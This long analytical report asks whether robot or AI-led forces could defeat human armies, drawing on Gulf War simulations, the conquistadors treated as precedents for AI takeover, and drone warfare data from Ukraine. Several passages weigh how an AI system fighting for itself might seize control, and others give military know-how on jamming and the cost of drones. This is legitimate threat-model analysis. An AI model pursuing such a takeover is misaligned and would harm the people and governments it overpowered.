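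### The Gulf War and 73 Easting

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and early the next year an American-led coalition of 795,000 troops drove it out. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) reports that the coalition lost 240 dead, fewer than one soldier in 3,000. That loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. The most accurate published forecast of coalition losses was about three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

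Estimates of Iraqi deaths in the 1991 Gulf War vary too much to give a useful ratio for the whole war, but the vehicle losses are clearer. The US VII Corps, which made the main attack, destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and 1,224 armoured troop carriers. It lost at most 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, a loss-exchange ratio of about 70 to 1.

The best-documented fight took place on February 26, 1991, near a map line called 73 Easting. A US cavalry regiment advancing through a sandstorm ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. One troop, with nine M1 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles, hit 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles and about 600 men, while Iraqi fire had destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

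The coalition had set out to free Kuwait and did so. Saddam Hussein stayed in power in Baghdad until a second war in 2003.

### Biddle's explanation

The American military scholar Stephen Biddle argues that such results depend heavily on force employment, meaning how an army uses its forces. This includes using cover, dispersion, suppressive fire and reserves, and having infantry, tanks and artillery work together. *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of his later book *Military Power*, contrasts this view with the traditional emphasis on technology and numbers.

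Biddle argues that in the 1991 Gulf War, superior weapons let a skilled attacker punish Iraqi mistakes with unusual severity. He rejects simpler explanations. Bombing had not destroyed the Iraqi army, since about 2,000 of its tanks survived the air campaign and at least 600 of those belonged to divisions that fought back. Advanced tanks cannot fully explain the result, because the US Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army despite having mostly 1960s models without thermal sights, which detect heat and so work in darkness and dust. Numbers explain little at the battle of 73 Easting, where the attackers were outnumbered.

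The Republican Guard had made elementary mistakes. Its soldiers piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles marked each position on a flat plain and didn't stop a modern tank round. Observation posts failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had also learned to stay out of their vehicles and to run for air-raid shelters when explosions began. Many probably did so when the American tanks opened fire, so the bombing helped the ground attack even where it had destroyed few tanks.

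Biddle tested the argument using computer re-creations of the battle in which analysts changed one or two conditions at a time. The attackers had about 70 armoured vehicles.

| Iraqi defence | American attack | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions, no warning (as in the battle) | As in the battle | 2 |
| Poor positions, warning | As in the battle | about 2 |
| Dug-in positions, no warning | As in the battle | 5 |
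| Dug-in positions, warning | As in the battle | almost 50 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions, warning | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Strung-out formation | more than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis corrected both errors, by digging in their vehicles and warning their crews, their losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. Iraqi losses per American loss fell from 43 to about 0.6, a seventyfold change, although neither side's weapons had changed. Correcting only one error hardly helped. Dug-in crews who got no warning were not ready to fight, and crews who were warned but sat behind sand piles could still be seen from much farther away than they could see.

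These runs call for some caution because they cover only one desert battle and assume that Iraqi troops performed to American standards in everything except the errors under test. The case with both errors corrected therefore describes a very good army with older tanks, not the real Republican Guard with better trenches. Still, a seventyfold change is larger than most plausible differences between one machine and another, which matters when estimating a robot's effectiveness ratio.

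### The case for technology

Those who credit technology for the victory over Iraq point to the coalition's command of the air, stealth aircraft, guided missiles and electronics. The Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018) describes their view that these made the Iraqis' combat experience from the long war with Iran irrelevant. Rochlin and Demchak report that sceptics warned that the war looked more like a structured training exercise after the first days of air combat, which made it a poor test of how weapons perform against serious opposition.

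In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) replies to the political scientist Daryl Press, who argued that either the technology or the skill would have been enough without the other. Press's main example for technology was the battle of Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi fire could not penetrate the M1's frontal armour even at close range. Biddle answers that at least 76 T-72s scored only between four and 11 hits there, against exposed targets, and that the Iraqis still knocked out four M1s by hitting their thinner side and rear armour. Because the Iraqi gunners were so poor, the battle is weak evidence about skilled defenders.

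Press cited Burqan as evidence that skill mattered, because lightly equipped Marines there repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss. Biddle objects that defenders have often repelled attacks with few losses, whereas the coalition mostly assaulted prepared positions.

Other critics gave more credit to aircraft. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts wrote that air power had "blinded, bloodied, pinned down, and frustrated" the Iraqi army before the ground war began. But after it began, the Iraqis still moved roughly five divisions into the path of VII Corps. They had also fought badly against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air. In *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, Press (2001) likewise concluded that air power was neither sufficient nor necessary, and gave much of the credit to the better training and equipment of American and British ground troops.

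How the same weapons would have done against a competent enemy is still disputed. The best evidence outside the simulations comes from the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert. In hundreds of mock battles there, a resident unit playing an enemy with T-72s almost always beat visiting units with M1A1s. The residents know the ground and fight on it all year, so the exercises probably make them look better than they are. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the better tank wins regardless of its crew.

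Biddle doubts that the Iraqis needed worse equipment to lose as they did, but he accepts that "gross inferiority" in weapons would be disabling in any era. He writes that an army from 2091 would not suffer Iraq's fate against an American force with the weapons of 1991, even if the soldiers from 2091 were no better than the Iraqis. Good tactics can therefore cancel a large gap in technology, but nobody has shown that they can cancel every gap, however large, including any that robots might create.

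### Vietnam and Afghanistan

The United States had more than 540,000 troops in Vietnam at the peak in 1969, and about 58,000 Americans died in the war. In 1995 Vietnam's government said that 1.1 million fighters on the communist side had died between 1954 and 1975, or about 19 for every American who died. Other estimates of communist deaths are less than half as high. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam's army took Saigon two years later.

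The ratio of 19 also leaves out South Vietnam's army, which lost perhaps 250,000 soldiers. Counting those losses brings the ratio below 4. The communist side could often limit its own losses by choosing when to fight and by withdrawing to recover in Laos and Cambodia, where American ground troops rarely followed.

Success in the 1991 Gulf War revived confidence that technology could spare the United States such wars. Substantial local forces fought on the ground during the air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo, as Malkasian points out in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, but many concluded that air power could largely achieve American aims by itself. Afghanistan at first seemed to confirm this view. In late 2001, American aircraft, a small number of special forces and Afghan militias drove the Taliban from power within about two months.

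The Taliban recovered, partly in refuges in Pakistan, and fought for another 20 years against a foreign force that at its largest included about 100,000 Americans. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that more than 50,000 insurgents died, against about 2,400 American troops, a ratio of more than 20 to one. But more than 65,000 Afghan soldiers and police died on the American side, so the alliance as a whole lost more fighters than it killed. In August 2021 the Taliban entered Kabul almost without a fight.

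It is easy to make the same mistake with loss figures for robots. If a drone unit kills 20 enemy soldiers for each pilot it loses, but the infantry beside it dies in large numbers, the 20-to-1 ratio applies only to the drone unit, not to the whole army.

A force of machines might let a democracy stay in such a war for longer, because casualties wear down public support. Low American losses probably helped the United States to stay in Afghanistan for so long. But although fewer than 30 American troops a year died there from 2015 onwards, the Afghan government still could not survive without American forces. It had failed to use the extra time to win enough support or build an army that would fight on its own.

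### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In a 2020 forum essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo collected three cases in which a tiny force seems to have won lasting control. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

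Kokotajlo argues that modest advantages in technology, strategy and diplomacy can be enough to take over the world. He was responding to people who thought that nobody could do so without first having more power than everyone else combined. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. After reading more history, he reported in a talk, published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed.

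Local allies are the most serious problem with using these cases as evidence about weapons. Kokotajlo himself told critics that 98 percent of Cortés's army was native, or about 49 allies for each Spaniard. Cortés fought the Aztecs and also their subjects and rivals, many of whom later joined him. When the capital rose against him in 1520, he lost several hundred Spaniards in a single night's retreat, despite their steel and horses.

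Another objection is that disease helped the conquistadors. Smallpox killed a large part of the population of Mexico during the war. In Peru, before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic probably killed the emperor and set off a civil war over the succession. Before doing his reading, Kokotajlo guessed in *predictions questions about conquistadors* that disease had mattered in Peru mainly by reducing the number of native troops and starting that war. He also guessed that steel armour and horses had mattered more than guns.

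He answers the objection by correctly pointing out that disease played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso took fortified harbours that his ships could supply and did not try to rule an inland empire, so the case without disease is also the one with the most limited aim. Much of the evidence for the other two cases comes from the conquerors, which is a further weakness. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts recast the conquest as a just war and portrayed the people they described as childlike, which makes it hard to judge how much of the planning and fighting the allies did.

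One critic objected that a conqueror must leave troops behind to hold each new territory and can't easily turn the conquered into soldiers. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés did turn them into soldiers, launching expeditions against neighbouring states with native armies soon after the Aztecs fell. The historical record supports him, and Kitchener's Sudanese battalions are further evidence. But the conquistadors show that a small group can win a country by getting its people to fight one another, which is different from the claim about robots. Their victories are weak evidence on whether a small group could defeat a trained army that stayed united.

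### How far the cases apply to robots

The British historian Michael Howard wrote in *How Much Can Technology Change Warfare?* that it is unwise for soldiers to look to history for "lessons". His caution applies to these cases, because people remember Omdurman and 73 Easting for their extreme results. A fair sample would include more battles like the one Hicks lost.

Even a biased sample of battles can show what an extreme result requires. At Omdurman and 73 Easting, the losing side stayed visible at distances where it could not hit back. A robot force would get similar results only if soldiers kept exposing themselves to it, and after more than four years of drone warfare in Ukraine, both armies disperse, dig in and hide. They also have their own drones, whereas the Mahdists had nothing to match massed Maxim guns and gunboats. But the simulations suggest that if robots have good enough sensors,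 hiding well but reacting late could be almost as dangerous for defenders as not hiding at all.

Robots differ from past armies in how they acquire skill. The coalition's crews had trained for years, and Iraq could not have bought that training along with its tanks. A developer who writes good tactical software can copy it into every robot overnight, so a robot force without military experience might avoid the kind of mistakes that ruined the Republican Guard. Copying the software also spreads any flaw in it to the whole force. No army in these cases could copy skill this way, so we cannot tell from them whether the benefit or the risk would be larger in an AI-led force.

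Machines look weakest beside these past armies in political control. Kitchener and Cortés commanded men who could speak to the population, collect taxes and recruit more soldiers, and the Americans in Kabul had hundreds of thousands of Afghans on the payroll. A small faction, or an AI system fighting for itself, would first have to find people to do this work, so Cortés's skill at winning allies is a closer precedent for them than Kitchener's machine guns.

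## Killing soldiers and being shot down: drones in the air

Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, so the war provides the best data on how quickly machines can put soldiers out of action and how much that costs. But most of the data come from one of the two armies, and people fly nearly all the drones. The contests between AI and trained pilots have taken place in simulators, on race courses and over test ranges.

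### From detection to strike

An FPV attack usually begins when a separate scouting drone finds a soldier or vehicle, using a thermal camera at night. The scout's crew passes the position to a strike team several kilometres behind the front. The strike team flies an FPV drone to the area, guided by a navigator who may also be watching the scout's video. The pilot identifies the target and dives at it, and the charge must then explode for the attack to succeed. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, reports that drones supply 86 percent of Ukrainian commanders' targeting data.

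Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025 and kept a record of what went wrong. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* reports that 43 percent of the team's sorties hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down another 31 percent. In about 10 percent, the drone hit but its charge failed. Interference from other drones and from Ukraine's own jammers each caused about 3 percent to fail. That leaves roughly one sortie in ten for everything else, including dead batteries, trees and power lines.

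The success rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent if it counts missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground. Even in ideal conditions, a strike came about 15 minutes after the request, whereas a good mortar crew needs less than five. Another weapon had already hit most of the team's targets, so many of its successful strikes probably caused no new casualties.

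This is one team's experience, and the technology has improved since. But other Ukrainian sources give a similar range of 20 to 50 percent, according to *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026). The paper calculates an attack's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities that the drone works, survives the enemy's countermeasures, reaches the target, hits it and does enough damage. If each of these five steps succeeds 85 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds only 44 percent of the time.

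In the paper's example, an FPV drone disables an ordinary armoured vehicle in 50 percent of attacks, but only 19 percent when the vehicle has added protection and the enemy has jammers and guns. A loitering munition, a military-grade attack drone that costs about 35 times as much, succeeds in about 80 percent of attacks in the first case and 47 percent in the second. These figures are the author's estimates, and the lower FPV figure may still be too high. Data from Ukrainian special operators show that it takes 10 to 15 FPV drones on average to disable a heavily modified Russian vehicle, which implies a success rate of 7 to 10 percent per drone.

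### Who counts the casualties

Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, estimated in January 2026 that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of deaths and injuries on both sides of the war in Ukraine (AzVision, *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations puts the share within the kill zone at 75 to 85 percent.

Ukraine's army reported 46,230 Russians killed or seriously wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of them, or 71 percent, to drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Units upload video of each strike to DELTA, and the government defence-technology body Brave1 checks it. Units earn points for verified strikes and exchange them for more drones and other equipment.

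Video makes these claims more reliable than most wartime body counts, but a clip may show an explosion without showing how badly it wounded the soldier, and the points give units a reason to claim as much as they can. Drones also film their own strikes, while mine and artillery hits often go unfilmed, so a count based on video will tend to favour drones.

The casualty counts for January 2026 fit together poorly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drones flew three sorties per minute in January* (2026) reports that drones hit 30,618 Russian soldiers that month, and that all weapons together killed or seriously wounded nearly 32,000. These counts would put the drones' share at about 96 percent, which is hard to believe.

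*Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (Lidovky.cz, 2026) reports that a NATO official put Russian losses at 455,000 killed and wounded since the start of 2026, and at about 50,000 a month from September. Ukraine attributes more than 320,000 casualties to drones over roughly the same period, or about 70 percent of NATO's total. NATO may rely partly on Ukrainian reports, though, so its estimate may not be a fully independent check on Ukraine's figure. Attributing 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties to drones looks reasonable, but the evidence does not support a more precise share.

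The evidence on Russian drones is much more limited. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian specialist who said that FPV attacks along roads caused 70 percent of the injuries treated at one medical facility near Pokrovsk. He did not name the facility, and its patients included civilians.

### Drones and dollars per soldier

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military under Robert Brovdi, publish the most detailed figures. In January 2026 they used 37,054 FPV drones and hit 9,381 soldiers, or about four drones per soldier. This ratio is only a rough guide, because many of the drones attacked vehicles, dugouts and equipment, and reusable bombers caused some of the casualties.

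UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) gives Brovdi's figures for September to November: 435,700 strike missions, 188,145 targets hit and 50,289 soldiers killed or wounded. The hit rate was 43 percent, the same as Jajcay's, although the drone mix differed. There were nearly nine strike missions for each soldier killed or wounded, including missions against other targets.

Jajcay's figures allow a separate estimate of the cost. A sortie used about $500 of materiel:

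- At a hit rate of 43 percent, each hit costs $500 ÷ 0.43, or about $1,160.
- If a quarter of the drones bought never fly and have no salvage value, the cost per hit rises to about $1,550.
- If only half the hits put a new soldier out of action, which is an assumption, the cost per soldier is about $3,100.

Brovdi himself puts the cost at $1,050 per soldier for the autumn and $859 for November. This probably leaves out a lot of spending, because $1,050 for each of 50,289 soldiers is about $53 million, or only $121 per strike mission. He may be counting only the drones sent against soldiers, or many missions may have used reusable drones that drop cheap munitions.

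None of these figures includes pilots' pay and training, scouting drones or repairs. In Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them* (2026), Brovdi says that for one pilot to make a kill, "a whole machine must work behind him". But even at $3,100 per soldier, the drones needed to put 300,000 soldiers out of action would cost $930 million, which a medium-sized state could afford. The price of small drones is therefore unlikely to stop a robot force.

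Brovdi claims that his force, which has 2 percent of the army's personnel, inflicts 400 Russian losses for every Ukrainian lost (DroneXL 2026, citing a profile in The Economist). His autumn figures give a ratio of about 610 to 1, but they compare 50,289 Russians killed or wounded with 82 of his own soldiers killed. Euromaidan Press estimates that Russia had 1.3 wounded for every soldier killed in 2025. At that rate, the ratio of Russians killed to Ukrainians killed would be about 270 to 1.

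Even this lower ratio leaves out the losses of the infantry in front of the pilots, and critics say Brovdi's units are better supplied than the rest of the army. For these reasons, neither 270 nor 400 can be used as an effectiveness ratio.

### The kill zone

Estimates of the kill zone's width vary, partly because some measure outwards from the front line and others across the whole belt. In August 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy described it as 10 to 20 kilometres deep. Večernji list's *Ukrajinska 'zona smrti' se širi* reports that by mid-2026 a Ukrainian security official put it at up to 50 kilometres in some sectors, while a deputy foreign minister said 20 to 40. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) gives a band of 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres).

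The danger within the zone is greatest near the front line. Brovdi's units hit their targets at an average distance of 3.55 kilometres, even though that average includes raids on Moscow and Siberia, and most front-line strikes took place within 1.5 kilometres of the line. A soldier who leaves his hole at the front will probably encounter a drone, and even a truck 20 kilometres back may encounter one.

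The analyst Rob Lee told NPR that Ukraine has fewer than 10 soldiers per mile in many places, mostly underground in groups of two to four. They act mainly as spotters, reporting Russian movements to drone teams behind them. One group of soldiers took four hours to walk a kilometre because they had to hide whenever they heard a drone. Some soldiers hold positions in the zone for long periods, but neither army can gather a large force without the enemy noticing and attacking it.

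### AI against trained pilots

The best-known contest between AI and a military pilot took place in August 2020. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had eight teams write software to fly a simulated F-16 in close-range combat. The winning program, written by a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The Center for Public Integrity reports that Banger, who flew with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick, never fired a shot.

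The rules favoured the software. Aviation Week's *DARPA* notes that it had perfect information about both aircraft, which let it exploit its very precise control. Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* reports that the software also flew straight at its opponent in a way that US training rules forbid. The programme's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, suspected it might have been exploiting a quirk of the simulator, and told The Next Web (2020) that simulation is "doomed to succeed".

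AI next flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In 2023, the X-62A flew under AI control against an F-16 with a human pilot, but the US Air Force did not publish a score. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* reports that in April 2026 it made 27 AI-controlled intercepts against a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights. The AI used live data from an infrared sensor on the aircraft instead of the perfect information it had in 2020.

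Even so, an intercept in these tests meant steering into a tactical position, and nobody shot anything down. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) is also a press release from the company that developed the AI agent. A safety pilot was on board throughout, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. In November Saab announced that its own AI agent had flown a Gripen E fighter in combat scenarios at ranges where pilots cannot see their opponents. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* describes the flights as validating training done in simulation. Saab gave no score against human pilots.

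Drone racing is closer to what an FPV pilot does. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., Nature, 2023) describes races between a drone flown by software called Swift and three human champions on an indoor course of seven gates. Swift used only the drone's onboard camera and motion sensors. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after hitting a gate and two because it was slower. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former league champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi.

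These races are better evidence than the simulated dogfight because they tested real flying with real sensors. But the gates stood still, the software had trained for the course, and nobody tried to hide, mislead the drone or shoot it down. The races show that software can fly a small drone as well as the best human pilots, but not that it can find a soldier under a bush or tell him from a decoy.

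Jajcay's figures suggest that at most about one sortie in ten failed for reasons that a champion pilot could have prevented, so perfect flying would have raised the hit rate from 43 percent to no more than about 53 percent. Drones that needed no radio link could gain more, because jamming and interference caused 37 percent of sorties to fail. If those sorties had succeeded as often as the rest, the hit rate would have been about 68 percent. For a robot force, the main benefit of AI pilots may therefore be that they need no radio link to a human.

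### The Hedgehog exercise

Drones can do far more damage to an army that has not adapted to them. In May 2025, more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries took part in Hedgehog, an exercise in Estonia. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that in one scenario, about 10 Ukrainians playing the enemy faced a force of several thousand that included a British brigade. In about half a day, the Ukrainians "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and carried out 30 other mock strikes.

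Aivar Hanniotti, an Estonian who led an opposing drone unit of about 100 people, said his side had been able to eliminate two battalions in a day. Participants said the NATO troops moved about in the open, left their vehicles and tents uncamouflaged, and never found the drone teams.

The headline that ten people crippled a NATO brigade is overstated. Mock strikes don't account for dud warheads. At the success rates in *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions*, destroying 17 vehicles would take about 34 FPV drones if the vehicles were unprotected and about 90 if they were well defended. At 15 minutes per sortie, 90 attacks would take one pilot more than 22 hours. Several pilots could finish in half a day, but only if they had a large stock of drones and were not under attack. An Estonian officer also said that the exercise was meant to stress units as quickly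 as possible, so it was not a fair test of which side would win a war.

Hedgehog is better evidence about tactics than about drones. The losing side was easy to see and slow to react, like the Iraqi tanks at 73 Easting. The same ten Ukrainians would have found far fewer targets against a Ukrainian brigade. But an army can take years to learn to hide and react quickly, and a robot force that attacked before its opponent had learned this could do much better than we would expect from the figures from Ukraine.

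### Shooting drones down

Soldiers can counter drones in several ways besides jamming. Interceptor drones, which ram other drones or explode beside them, have some of the best results. Brovdi's forces used 2,272 interceptors in January 2026 and reported destroying 2,128 Russian reconnaissance and strike drones, or about one per interceptor. Other weapons may have destroyed some of those drones.

Ukrainian drones brought down more than 32,000 Russian drones in all of 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. Molloy reports that Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month that year. If Russia used drones at a similar rate, interceptors stopped only a small share of them. Interceptors are most useful against scouts and larger drones, which fly for longer and cost more. Destroying a scout can also prevent several FPV attacks, because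 the strike teams lose sight of their targets.

Air defence against long-range drones is much more effective. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, 28 percent of the strike drones in Russia's Shahed-type attacks hit their targets in December 2025. The figure fell to 8 percent in some very large raids deep into Ukraine, but reached 70 to 80 percent on days with 100 to 200 drones. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites a British study which found that about 10 percent of Ukrainian strike drones reach well-defended targets in Russia. Russia cannot defend every site, so Ukraine has learned to choose targets that are less well defended.

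At the front, soldiers rely on simpler defences. Verkkouutiset's *Droonit muuttivat kaiken* describes thousands of kilometres of netting over main roads and troops who ride in pickups with shotguns and machine guns. Neither gives full protection. Reliable figures for nets and shotguns alone are scarce, but it takes 10 to 15 drones to knock out a heavily modified vehicle, so screens, cages and gunners together seem to help a great deal. They gain time and use up the enemy's drones, though the vehicle may still be lost.

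Armies can also counter drones by attacking their pilots. Brovdi's forces reported hitting 1,012 Russian launch points in January 2026. A fully autonomous force would have fewer pilots to attack, but people or machines would still have to store, charge and launch its drones near the front.

Laser and microwave weapons could cost very little per shot. In August 2025 the American company Epirus said its Leonidas microwave weapon had disabled all 61 drones in a demonstration, 49 of them with a single pulse. That November, Britain's defence ministry said its DragonFire laser had shot down fast drones in a trial, at about £10 a shot. The makers and their customers chose the conditions for these tests. Fog and smoke weaken a laser, and a large vehicle carrying either weapon would be an attractive target in the kill zone. Microwave weapons most threaten a robot force that attacks in swarms, because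 one pulse can disable many drones.

### Which side is gaining

The monthly number of Russian soldiers hit by Ukrainian drones doubled in the second half of 2025, from 16,262 in July to 33,019 in December, according to Forces News. It has hardly grown since then, even though monthly strikes have more than doubled. The table combines monthly strike counts from *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, with the ministry's casualty figures in Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026).

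| Month in 2026 | Verified drone strikes | Soldiers killed or wounded by drones | Strikes per soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 105,800 | almost 30,000 | 3.5 |
| February | 105,300 | over 26,000 | 4.0 |
| March | 157,200 | almost 34,000 | 4.6 |
| April | 160,729 | 33,961 | 4.7 |
| May | 181,128 | 30,548 | 5.9 |
| June | 200,218 | 27,072 | 7.4 |

There were more than 257,000 strikes in October, a record. If soldiers were hit at the same rate all month as in the first 25 days, the total was about 34,500, which is again more than seven strikes per soldier hit.

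Part of the change may come from Ukraine's choice of targets. The strikes include vehicles, radars, ground robots and other drones, and units earn points for hitting these too. Leaves also hide soldiers in early summer, though that can't explain what happened in October. The most likely other reason is that soldiers have become harder to find. Some Russians now crawl towards the front for days under cloaks that hide their body heat, covering tens or hundreds of metres a night. Lanchester's linear law describes much the same effect, in which extra weapons are used more for searching when targets are scarce.

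Soldiers who survive by hiding cannot mass for an attack, and their wounded are hard to evacuate. Russia had three wounded for every soldier killed in 2022, compared with 1.3 in 2025. Latvia's intelligence service concludes that drones make the war more dynamic locally but reduce either side's chance of a strategic breakthrough.

Drones are therefore gaining against vehicles and anyone who has to move, but they have made little progress since the start of 2026 against soldiers who can stay hidden. At longer range, air defence still stops most drones that attack well-protected targets. The gains against moving targets would help a defending robot force, which mainly needs to stop people from moving. An attacking force would have to find and remove soldiers who are already under cover, and its own ground machines would be as exposed as any other vehicle.

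Heavy losses alone have not yet stopped the Russian army. Zelenskyy set a goal of inflicting 50,000 Russian losses a month, more than he thought Russia could probably replace. The NATO official estimated that Russian losses reached that level in the autumn of 2026. Over the year, Russia had recruited about 415,000 soldiers against losses of 455,000, so its army was shrinking, but only slowly. The official said that Moscow was preparing for a possible new mobilisation.

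## Keeping robots under control when links are cut

Most combat robots depend on a radio link because a person steers them by live video. Lost links were the biggest single cause of failure in Jajcay's records. When the link drops, an ordinary FPV drone usually crashes, while a ground robot may stop in view of enemy drones.

This dependence also limits how many robots can fight at once. An army with 100,000 FPV drones but only 5,000 teams to fly them can use at most 5,000 drones at a time. The R in Lanchester's equations should therefore count only the robots that someone is steering at that moment.

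### Why links fail

A jammer does not need a more powerful transmitter than the pilot's. It only has to produce a stronger signal at the drone's receiver. In open space, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If jammer and pilot transmit at the same power, on the same channel and with similar antennas, the ratio of jamming to useful signal at the drone is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \left(\frac{d_{\text{pilot}}}{d_{\text{jammer}}}\right)^2$$

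A drone that is 5 kilometres from its pilot and 1 kilometre from a jammer receives the jamming 25 times as strongly as the commands. The problem usually gets worse during an attack, because the drone flies away from its pilot and towards the enemy.

Terrain can cut a link without any enemy action. The radio signals that carry live video travel in nearly straight lines, so a hill, a wood or a block of flats can interrupt the picture. A diving drone may drop behind trees in the last seconds of its dive, when the pilot most needs to see. Ground robots are worse off because their antennas are always close to the ground.

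### Remedies that keep a person in control

Changing frequency is the cheapest remedy. A unit can retune its drones to a band that nearby jammers do not cover, or use radios that hop rapidly between channels. A jammer that spreads the same power over ten times as much spectrum can put only a tenth as much into each channel. But the enemy will eventually find the new band and build jammers for it, and the unit may then have to change the radios and antennas on its existing drones.

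A relay is a second radio, often on another drone or a mast, that passes signals between operator and robot. It can carry a link over a hill, and halving the distance a signal has to travel makes it four times as strong when it arrives. But a relay drone needs its own battery and often its own crew. If the enemy shoots it down, every robot using it loses its link.

Satellite links work at almost any distance, but the terminal adds weight and cost, so they suit boats and large drones better than small FPVs. Delay can also be a problem with satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. The video and the pilot's response together travel about 144,000 kilometres, which takes roughly half a second. Networks in low orbit, such as Starlink, avoid most of this delay.

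The owner of a commercial satellite network can also block its use in a military operation. Elon Musk has said that he refused an emergency request to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, because it would have supported an attack on the Russian fleet. A small group attempting a coup, or an AI system fighting for itself, would be more vulnerable to such a refusal than a state with its own satellites.

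Fibre-optic cable avoids jamming altogether and gives the pilot a clear picture until impact, even behind a hill or inside a building. But the drone must carry the spool, so it can carry less weight in explosives or batteries. Cable left on the ground may also lead the enemy towards the pilot.

These remedies let a force keep fighting under heavier jamming, but none of them reduces the number of operators, so the force still needs people for nearly every machine in action.

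### Does terminal guidance work?

Terminal guidance needs a link only until the pilot has selected a target. The most widely quoted results come from a CSIS report summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. According to the report, terminal guidance raises FPV hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Units that used to need eight or nine drones per target often need only one or two.

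These figures come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and drone manufacturers, not from a controlled test. Units with the new software may also have had better pilots or easier targets, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting high numbers.

We can roughly check the CSIS rates against Jajcay's records. His team reached the target in about 53 percent of sorties, including the 10 percent in which the charge then failed. Without jamming or interference, the share would have been about 84 percent, so a rate of 70 to 80 percent is believable for a competent team that loses few drones on the way. But the starting rate of 10 to 20 percent looks low next to Jajcay's 53 percent, so a team like his would have gained much less than the roughly fivefold improvement in the CSIS figures.

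Even a modest gain in hit rate would justify the price of a guidance module. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, offers one for $50 to $100. At Jajcay's figure of $500 per sortie, a $100 module pays for itself if it raises the rate of successful hits from 43 percent to about 52 percent.

The software cannot save a drone that jamming brings down before the pilot has a target in view. A longer target-recognition range lets the pilot hand over control before the drone reaches the strongest jamming. CSIS reports that this range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. A user quoted by Radio Svoboda says the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away, even when the person may not see it.

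### How much autonomy is in combat use

By late 2026, software in Ukraine was navigating drones without satellite signals, recognising vehicles and soldiers, and following a target once a person had selected it. It also helped people find targets. The Decoder describes Zvook, a network of listening stations that identifies drones by their sound up to 4.8 kilometres away and passes the result to DELTA within 12 seconds. Each station costs about $500, and 1.6 percent of alarms are false.

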